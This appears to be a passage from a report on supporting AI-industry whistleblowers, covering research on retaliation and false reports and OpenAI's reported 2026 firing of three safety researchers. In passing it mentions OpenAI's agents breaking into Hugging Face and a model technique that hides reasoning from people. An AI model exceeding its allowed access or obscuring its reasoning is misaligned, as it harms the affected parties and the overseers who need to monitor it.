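The closest evidence on equity comes from Call, Kedia and Rajgopal. As Bigus and Momsen summarise it, employees were less likely to report misconduct externally when their company granted rank-and-file staff more unvested stock options. Columbia Business School's *New Research Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-Blowers* says companies often grant options in order to discourage reports. The correlation alone doesn't prove that motive, because companies also use options to recruit people.

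Employees with stock options might stay quiet because they fear forfeiting the options, or because a scandal would make the options worth less. A donor's guarantee to replace what they forfeit would address only the first concern. If employees worry mostly about a fall in the options' value, even a generous guarantee might change few decisions.

### Lawyers and support organisations

It is hard to measure how much a lawyer improves a whistleblower's chances. Contingency lawyers choose strong cases, so their clients would win more often even if the lawyers added nothing. People in serious trouble are also more likely to look for a lawyer, which could make representation seem harmful. A convincing study would need some randomness in who gets a lawyer, such as a lottery held by a fund that doesn't have enough money for all its good applicants.

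Bigus and Momsen think specialised lawyers usually strengthen a whistleblower's position, partly because some US programmes accept anonymous reports only through a lawyer. They add that lawyers paid on contingency have an interest in a bigger case, which can raise the whistleblower's own costs if the case fails.

The review also covers indirect evidence from Heese, Krishnan and Ramasubramanian, who found that whistleblowers were more likely to bring fraud cases in courts where the Justice Department was more willing to intervene. When the department joins a False Claims Act case, its lawyers take over most of the work, so the whistleblower gains a much better-funded ally. The finding suggests that people respond to strong legal backing. But some whistleblowers may have had a choice of courts and picked one where the department was more likely to intervene, in which case the total number of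 reports might not have risen.

The evidence on support organisations is less encouraging. In a sample of South Korean cases, Park, Bjørkelo and Blenkinsopp found that superiors and colleagues bullied external whistleblowers more often than they bullied other employees. Support from the government or nonprofits didn't make the bullying less frequent. This isn't very surprising, because a nonprofit that pays for a whistleblower's therapy still can't control how her manager treats her. People who suffer the worst bullying may also be the most likely to ask for help, which would hide some of the benefit of support.

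### What stops AI staff from speaking

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) draws on an anonymous survey by OAISIS/Third Opinion, which indicates that AI employees either don't know how to report a concern or fear retaliation for reporting one. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another didn't know of any government channel and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement. A third thought an anonymous tip to a journalist might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel.

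Wilson and colleagues present this as early evidence and acknowledge that people who fear retaliation are hard to survey. A few quotations can't show how common these views are. They also argue for a new law, and the organisations behind the paper include Psst and OAISIS/Third Opinion, which both work with whistleblowers.

Still, the answers suggest that different insiders need different help. An hour with a free lawyer could correct the second respondent's belief about confidentiality, at least for reports of suspected crimes. The first respondent's fear is harder to address, because someone who is quietly given duller work may have no legal claim and no lost salary for a fund to replace. Beth Barnes also put informal pressure ahead of financial penalties when explaining why OpenAI researchers kept quiet.

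Similar doubts are common outside AI. Leonelli surveyed almost 4,000 employees and found that about half thought regulators were unwilling or unable to act against companies, and 59% believed their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously. *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) reports both figures and tests whether information alone can change behaviour.

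The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, issued press releases about violations only when the penalty was above a certain amount. Heese and Leonelli compared counties where OSHA issued a press release with counties in the same state where the penalty was too small for one. Their sample included 554 press releases between 2003 and 2023. Tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%, or 0.72 extra tips per press release over six months, and then the effect disappeared.

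The increase was concentrated in states with high union membership, and it was significant only when the news media covered the press release. Heese and Leonelli interpret the union result as a sign that information works better when workers are less afraid of retaliation. If the same is true in AI, a directory of lawyers will help more when insiders also know that someone will pay their bills. The six-month limit suggests that support organisations need to keep reminding AI staff that they exist.

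How support organizations describe the risks may matter too. Florida Atlantic University reports an experiment by Wainberg and Perreault in which graduate students with auditing experience were less willing to report when a hotline's policy vividly described possible retaliation and the protections against it. AIWI's funding page sets out what a serious case can cost. An insider needs to know this before deciding, but it might be better to hear it from a lawyer who can say which costs apply to her.

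### How far the findings apply to AI staff

The unemployment study is most relevant to contractors. A contractor who would lose $60,000 in pay is in a similar position to many workers in the study, and receiving a few months' income could plausibly change her decision about whether to report.

The same payment would cover little of Omar's loss. Suppose a factory worker expects to lose $20,000 in wages before she finds another job, and higher unemployment benefits cover $5,000 of it. Covering a quarter of Omar's $2.45 million loss would take about $612,000. In the better case, his grants came to $160,000, nearly all of it for lawyers. A worker who qualifies for unemployment benefits can also count on them before she complains, whereas Omar has to wait for a committee to decide on his grants. The study is therefore better evidence for a large, guaranteed payment than for the discretionary grants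 that exist now. If Omar has savings, he may need a smaller share of his loss covered than the factory worker does, but nobody can infer the right share from her behaviour.

Many AI dangers are legal. Bigus and Momsen report that employees are more willing to expose illegal conduct than conduct that is only unethical, so an insider worried about lawful conduct may need more encouragement. But in an experiment by Andon and colleagues, people who saw the misconduct as serious enough were willing to report it with or without a reward. An insider who thinks a model could kill thousands of people might speak up whatever the consequences for her. Support would help her recover but would not have changed her decision.

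Guthrie and Taylor (2017), in *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay*, found that 295 US adults were more inclined to report when the threat of retaliation was low, partly because they trusted the employer more. Experiments like this measure what people say they would do, and none of these participants risked a real job by answering.

The research also measures reports, or the intention to report, rather than safety halts. Ruth can send a tip to a regulator anonymously, but the company will know if she refuses to approve a training run. Her refusal also costs the company money immediately. She might therefore need more support to refuse than to report. But a halt doesn't require her to find an outside channel or reveal confidential information, which removes two of the worries in the AI survey. I expect guaranteed pay to lead to more halts, but we can't estimate how many from the existing studies.

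### False reports

Payment could attract people who invent or exaggerate a danger. Kuang, Lee and Qin examined 770 external reports of financial misconduct at listed US companies from 2004 to 2014. Only 237 (31%) were substantiated. Bigus and Momsen connect this low rate to US rules that require whistleblowers to show only a reasonable belief. But an unsubstantiated report can be true and impossible to prove. The data also begin six years before the Dodd-Frank rewards, so the 31% figure doesn't show how many weak reports those rewards attracted.

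*Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives more direct grounds for concern, because its laboratory experiment found that protection encouraged unfounded accusations as well as whistleblowing. Poor performers could use such accusations to save their jobs. A defence fund, which pays for a lawyer but can't stop a dismissal, creates less temptation to do this, while halt insurance creates more.

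In Givati's economic model, which Bigus and Momsen also describe, people who would lose a great deal by speaking need a very large reward to persuade them, but a very large reward also attracts liars. Beyond some point, the best policy in the model is to offer no reward at all. With millions of dollars of equity at stake, AI insiders could easily be past that point. Partial compensation avoids much of this problem, because it leaves an insider worse off than if she had kept her job.

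Field evidence suggests that making reporting easier brings in reports of real problems as well as weak complaints. Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. In the unemployment study, violations and penalties rose along with complaints. After OSHA's press releases, inspections rose by about 14% and violations by 21%. If the extra reports had been mostly false, inspectors should have found few additional violations.

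Better support can lead to more correct reports even if it lowers the share of reports that are correct. Suppose 100 insiders report and 31 are right. Better support then persuades another 30 to report, and about 15% of them are right, half the earlier rate. The overall share falls from 31% to 27%, but the regulator learns of four or five problems it would otherwise have missed. It also has to examine about 25 more reports that lead nowhere. Those reports may also hurt the companies, since Kuang and colleagues found that auditors charged companies more after an allegation, whether or not it was substantiated.

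Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on who checks the reports. Wilson and colleagues note that few people in government agencies have the technical knowledge to judge an AI system, so even 25 extra reports could cause a serious delay. Paying for early advice would reduce the burden on agencies. Before Ruth's concern reached a regulator, a lawyer working with a technical expert could tell her if she had misread the test plan, or help her explain the concern clearly if she had not.

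## How employers can reach contacts between insiders and outside helpers

If Ruth asks a lawyer, a support organisation or a technical expert about the training run, her employer may find out. It could search her laptop, ask to see her phone, or demand the helper's records in a lawsuit. It can also dismiss her over the contact without proving in public that she revealed a secret. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 is the best-documented recent case, although the two sides disagree about why it happened.

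### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The technique reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. That month OpenAI's security team called Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on the encrypted messaging app Signal.

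The Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) repeats the newspaper's account that OpenAI accused them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in the researchers' chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research.

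OpenAI has said little in public about what the fired safety researchers did. In a 9 October statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), it said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't describe the violations.

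The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and deny being the source of the Astra article. In a joint letter of 8 October they wrote that they didn't believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". They also gave separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluator it had asked to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. He says the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
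- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang, a programme manager, says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked.

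OpenAI had some reason to worry about security, since police had arrested one of its engineers weeks earlier for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The company may also be unable to describe a leaked design without spreading it further. And the researchers wrote in their own letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so the dispute over him may be about what counted as sensitive and who had the right to decide.

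But OpenAI's public account is hard to reconcile with Korbak's. Korbak says he heard that the firings were over communication with METR, while Forlini notes that the company didn't link the two. Without a written explanation or the messages, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a leak, used one as a pretext, or mistook permitted contact for a breach.

OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his account, the company also questioned him before his dismissal about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. An interview about one document can therefore produce evidence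 on other subjects, and an insider should talk to a lawyer before attending one.

### The congressional letter and what has followed

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three people OpenAI had fired had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

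No reply appears to be public, though OpenAI may have answered privately. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an earlier letter from Rep. Casar about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI answered that letter on 31 August, a week late, and largely pointed to material it or its evaluators had already published, according to the *OpenAI follow up letter* from Casar's office. The reply didn't mention that two employees had reportedly warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company was failing to monitor its newest models properly during tests.

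A letter like Casar's attracts attention but can't force anyone to answer, because members of the House minority can't issue subpoenas on their own. State attorneys general have more power. A group of Republican ones had told OpenAI on 4 August, in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), that they intended to take "decisive action". They also demanded that the company preserve records and that no employee suffer "any adverse action for engaging in any protected whistleblowing activity", as Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports.

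Korbak and Balesni both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the same break-in, so the attorneys general have an obvious reason to ask about the dismissals. It is not known whether they have. The attorneys general's demand also has a gap, because talking to an outside research group may not be protected whistleblowing.

No lawsuit by or against the three researchers is publicly known. It isn't known whether they have lawyers, whether they consulted any before handing over their phones, or whether a defence fund or donor is paying for help. They still have time to sue, since the usual deadlines for retaliation and wrongful dismissal claims in California are two years or more.

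A case under SB 53 would probably depend on what the dismissed employee had told people inside OpenAI. If Balesni had warned his managers that unreadable reasoning posed a serious enough danger, he could argue that the warning contributed to his dismissal. His chats with outsiders would then be central evidence for OpenAI's claim that it would have dismissed him anyway.

### Why a safety researcher is not a lawyer

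The law treats a conversation with a lawyer very differently from one with a technical expert such as Greenblatt or someone at METR. An insider might still feel that the natural person to ask about a dangerous model is the expert, who understands the technology and may reply sooner.

| Who the insider tells | Can the company demand the messages in a lawsuit? | Federal trade secret immunity | Counts as a report under SB 53 |
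|---|---|---|---|
| Her own lawyer | Normally no | Yes, about a suspected violation | No |
| California's Attorney General | Possibly | Yes, about a suspected violation | Yes, if the danger qualifies |
| An evaluator her employer hired | Yes | No, but she may share what the employer approved | No |
| An independent safety researcher | Yes | No | No |

Suppose Ruth sends a summary of her unfinished test to a friend at a safety nonprofit. Even if the friend means well, the company can obtain the message, question the friend under oath, and argue that Ruth broke her confidentiality agreement by sending it.

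Bringing the friend in through Ruth's lawyer would help only if the lawyer needs the friend's expertise to advise Ruth. Most conversations between researchers are about research, and copying in a lawyer doesn't make them privileged.

Contact with evaluators such as METR is more confusing, because staff may be allowed to tell them some things and not others. In an hour, a lawyer could advise a researcher in Korbak's position to ask his manager to confirm by email which systems he may discuss, with whom, and on which app. If a dispute followed, that email would be much better evidence than his memory of a meeting.

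A lawyer can't guarantee that the company will keep trusting an insider. Most employees in California work "at will", meaning that their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A company can therefore dismiss someone it suspects of leaking without first proving the leak in court.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Alex Turner and Psst's co-founder Amber Scorah accuse OpenAI of a double standard. In late September, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord under which AI companies would work with independent evaluators. Two days later, the company fired people who had reportedly shared information with evaluators. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but a company can, without contradiction, give an evaluator wide access through an official channel and forbid private conversations. The danger is that the evaluator then learns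 only what managers want it to know. Koch and Scorah work for organisations that support whistleblowers, so they have an interest in the question too.

### Work laptops and personal phones

An employer can usually read email, log the websites an employee visits and record what they copy on a work device. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Company* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer weren't privileged because she had sent them from her work account after her employer warned staff that it might monitor their messages. The court compared this to talking to the lawyer loudly in the employer's conference room with the door open.

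A personal phone gets more protection than a work phone, but that protection is limited. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking staff to disclose personal "social media", which it defines to include text and instant messages. An employer may still ask for messages it reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation, if it uses them only for that purpose.

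OpenAI could rely on that exception because it was investigating a suspected leak. The exception allows an employer to ask for relevant messages, but it is less clear that the company may ask someone to open an entire app while a security officer watches. The section also bars an employer from punishing an employee for refusing an unlawful request. If the request was lawful, she may lose her job for refusing.

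Suppose a security officer asks Ruth to unlock her phone on the Tuesday after she refuses to approve the run. If she has already spoken to a lawyer, she will know to ask what the company is looking for and for time to call the lawyer. She can also say that the phone contains privileged messages. The lawyer might offer a narrower search, in which an independent examiner looks only for messages to named people between certain dates.

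None of this stops the company from dismissing her that afternoon, but it makes her less likely to hand over all her private information, or her legal strategy, out of fear. California lawyers who come across the opposing side's privileged messages must generally stop reading and tell that side. A security officer scrolling through her Signal messages, though, may have read the important parts before any lawyer is involved.

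Encryption protects messages as they travel between phones, but it doesn't hide a chat once an insider has opened it herself. Support organisations can help her prepare, for example by advising her to lock the app and save sensitive contacts under names that don't reveal who they are.

Disappearing messages limit what a thief, a hacker or an employer can find, and many security trainers recommend them to everyone. But at OpenAI, the setting reportedly became part of the case against the researchers. It also removed evidence that could have cleared them, since nobody can now check whether a deleted message contained a model design. Someone who expects a lawsuit also has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, and a judge may penalise her for letting messages vanish after that point. It seems best to choose a setting early, on a lawyer's advice, and turn off automatic deletion as soon as a dispute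 looks likely.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits in 2025

A company can also try to get the messages from the outside helper with a subpoena, which is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In a US lawsuit, a lawyer for either side can send one to people who aren't part of the case without asking the judge first.

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits while it was fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of intimidation. Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees.

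Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas, apparently including LASST. It is unclear exactly what LASST's subpoena said or whether LASST handed anything over.

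Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the demands. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and Kwon argued that OpenAI was entitled to find out who was behind such groups and whether Musk was funding them. That is a fair question to ask about an organisation that joins a lawsuit, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state safety bill, unless it suspected Musk was involved in that too. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI and had criticised the right-to-warn letter a year earlier, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't look good.

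The courts seem to have settled very little. Calvin wrote that Encode objected to handing over its private messages and that OpenAI never replied. If so, no judge had to decide whether the objection was valid. He added that a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's general conduct in exchanging evidence with Musk. That criticism is some comfort to nonprofits, but it doesn't protect other organisations that receive subpoenas.

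### What a subpoena could get from a support organisation

OpenAI was looking for links to Musk, and nothing suggests it was trying to identify LASST's clients. But a request for all communications with former employees would cover a support organisation's clients even if the company wasn't looking for them.

A nonprofit's lawyer can object to the demand in writing under the federal rules, normally within 14 days. The company then has to ask a judge to enforce it, and may decide not to. If it does ask, the lawyer can argue that the demand is too broad, ask the judge to keep documents away from the company's managers, and withhold privileged messages.

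Legal privilege covers only some of the records that support organisations hold. Suppose Ruth applies to a fund for $20,000. Courts generally don't treat a client's identity, or who pays the lawyer, as privileged. Her employer might therefore find it easier to obtain her application form than her lawyer's memo, even though the form names them both and describes the retaliation she fears. The employer might also obtain emails with a housing provider or media adviser, unless the adviser was helping the lawyer give legal advice.

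Withholding a document can also reveal its source, because a party that claims privilege usually has to list what it is holding back, with enough detail for the other side to challenge the claim. If Psst's list showed a report from Ruth's company dated the weekend before the training run, her manager might guess that she had supplied it. Changing who holds the key to Psst's safe would not prevent this, but Psst's lawyers could ask the court to let them describe the documents by category instead.

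Nonprofits can also invoke the constitutional right to associate freely. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California protected a political campaign's internal messages because disclosing them could discourage people from taking part. That argument would help Encode protect discussions among its own staff, but it is less certain to cover messages between a support organisation and an insider, who is not part of that organisation.

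Objecting to a demand costs money even when the objection succeeds. Forty hours of legal work at $800 an hour comes to $32,000, or about 30% of The Signals Network's $105,000 annual budget for its whistleblower protection programme. A frontier developer could easily afford to send seven such demands. Pro bono lawyers can absorb some of the cost, but the organisation's own staff still have to search their files, which takes time they can't spend helping clients.

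The most reliable protection is not to have the information. An organisation can avoid asking for names on a first enquiry, keep legal files separate from fundraising and campaign files, and delete old enquiries on a fixed schedule. It has to adopt these habits before a dispute starts, because it can't lawfully destroy relevant records after a subpoena arrives. Deleting records can also hurt insiders. Ruth might need to prove two years later that she asked for help before her dismissal, so her lawyer should keep a copy even if the support organisation doesn't.

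LASST was at greater risk than an organisation that only helps individuals, because it also campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Campaigning gives a company a plausible reason to demand the organisation's records in a related lawsuit. An insider could sensibly ask whether the people handling her case share email accounts or files with the campaign staff.

### Lawsuits and loss of access

A company could go further and sue the helper. It might claim that a nonprofit encouraged Ruth to break her contract, or received trade secrets knowing she had no right to share them. The federal trade secret immunity doesn't expressly protect a support organisation that receives a secret without a lawyer's involvement.

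A helper can reduce this risk by refusing documents in a first message, as Psst does, and should never advise an insider to take files. California also has a law against lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues. It lets a defendant ask for early dismissal and recover legal fees if the judge grants it. That would help a nonprofit that had only published criticism or explained someone's rights, but it would help much less if the company had evidence that the nonprofit was holding a confidential model design.

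Some outside helpers have more to fear from losing a company's cooperation than from a lawsuit. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in in depth because OpenAI gave it access. In their joint letter, Korbak, Balesni and Wang worried that the company would use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving evaluators much narrower access. Such an evaluator has a reason to avoid unhappy staff, including those with something important to tell it. A lawyer can protect an insider's messages to the evaluator only in limited circumstances, and cannot make the company renew the evaluator's access.
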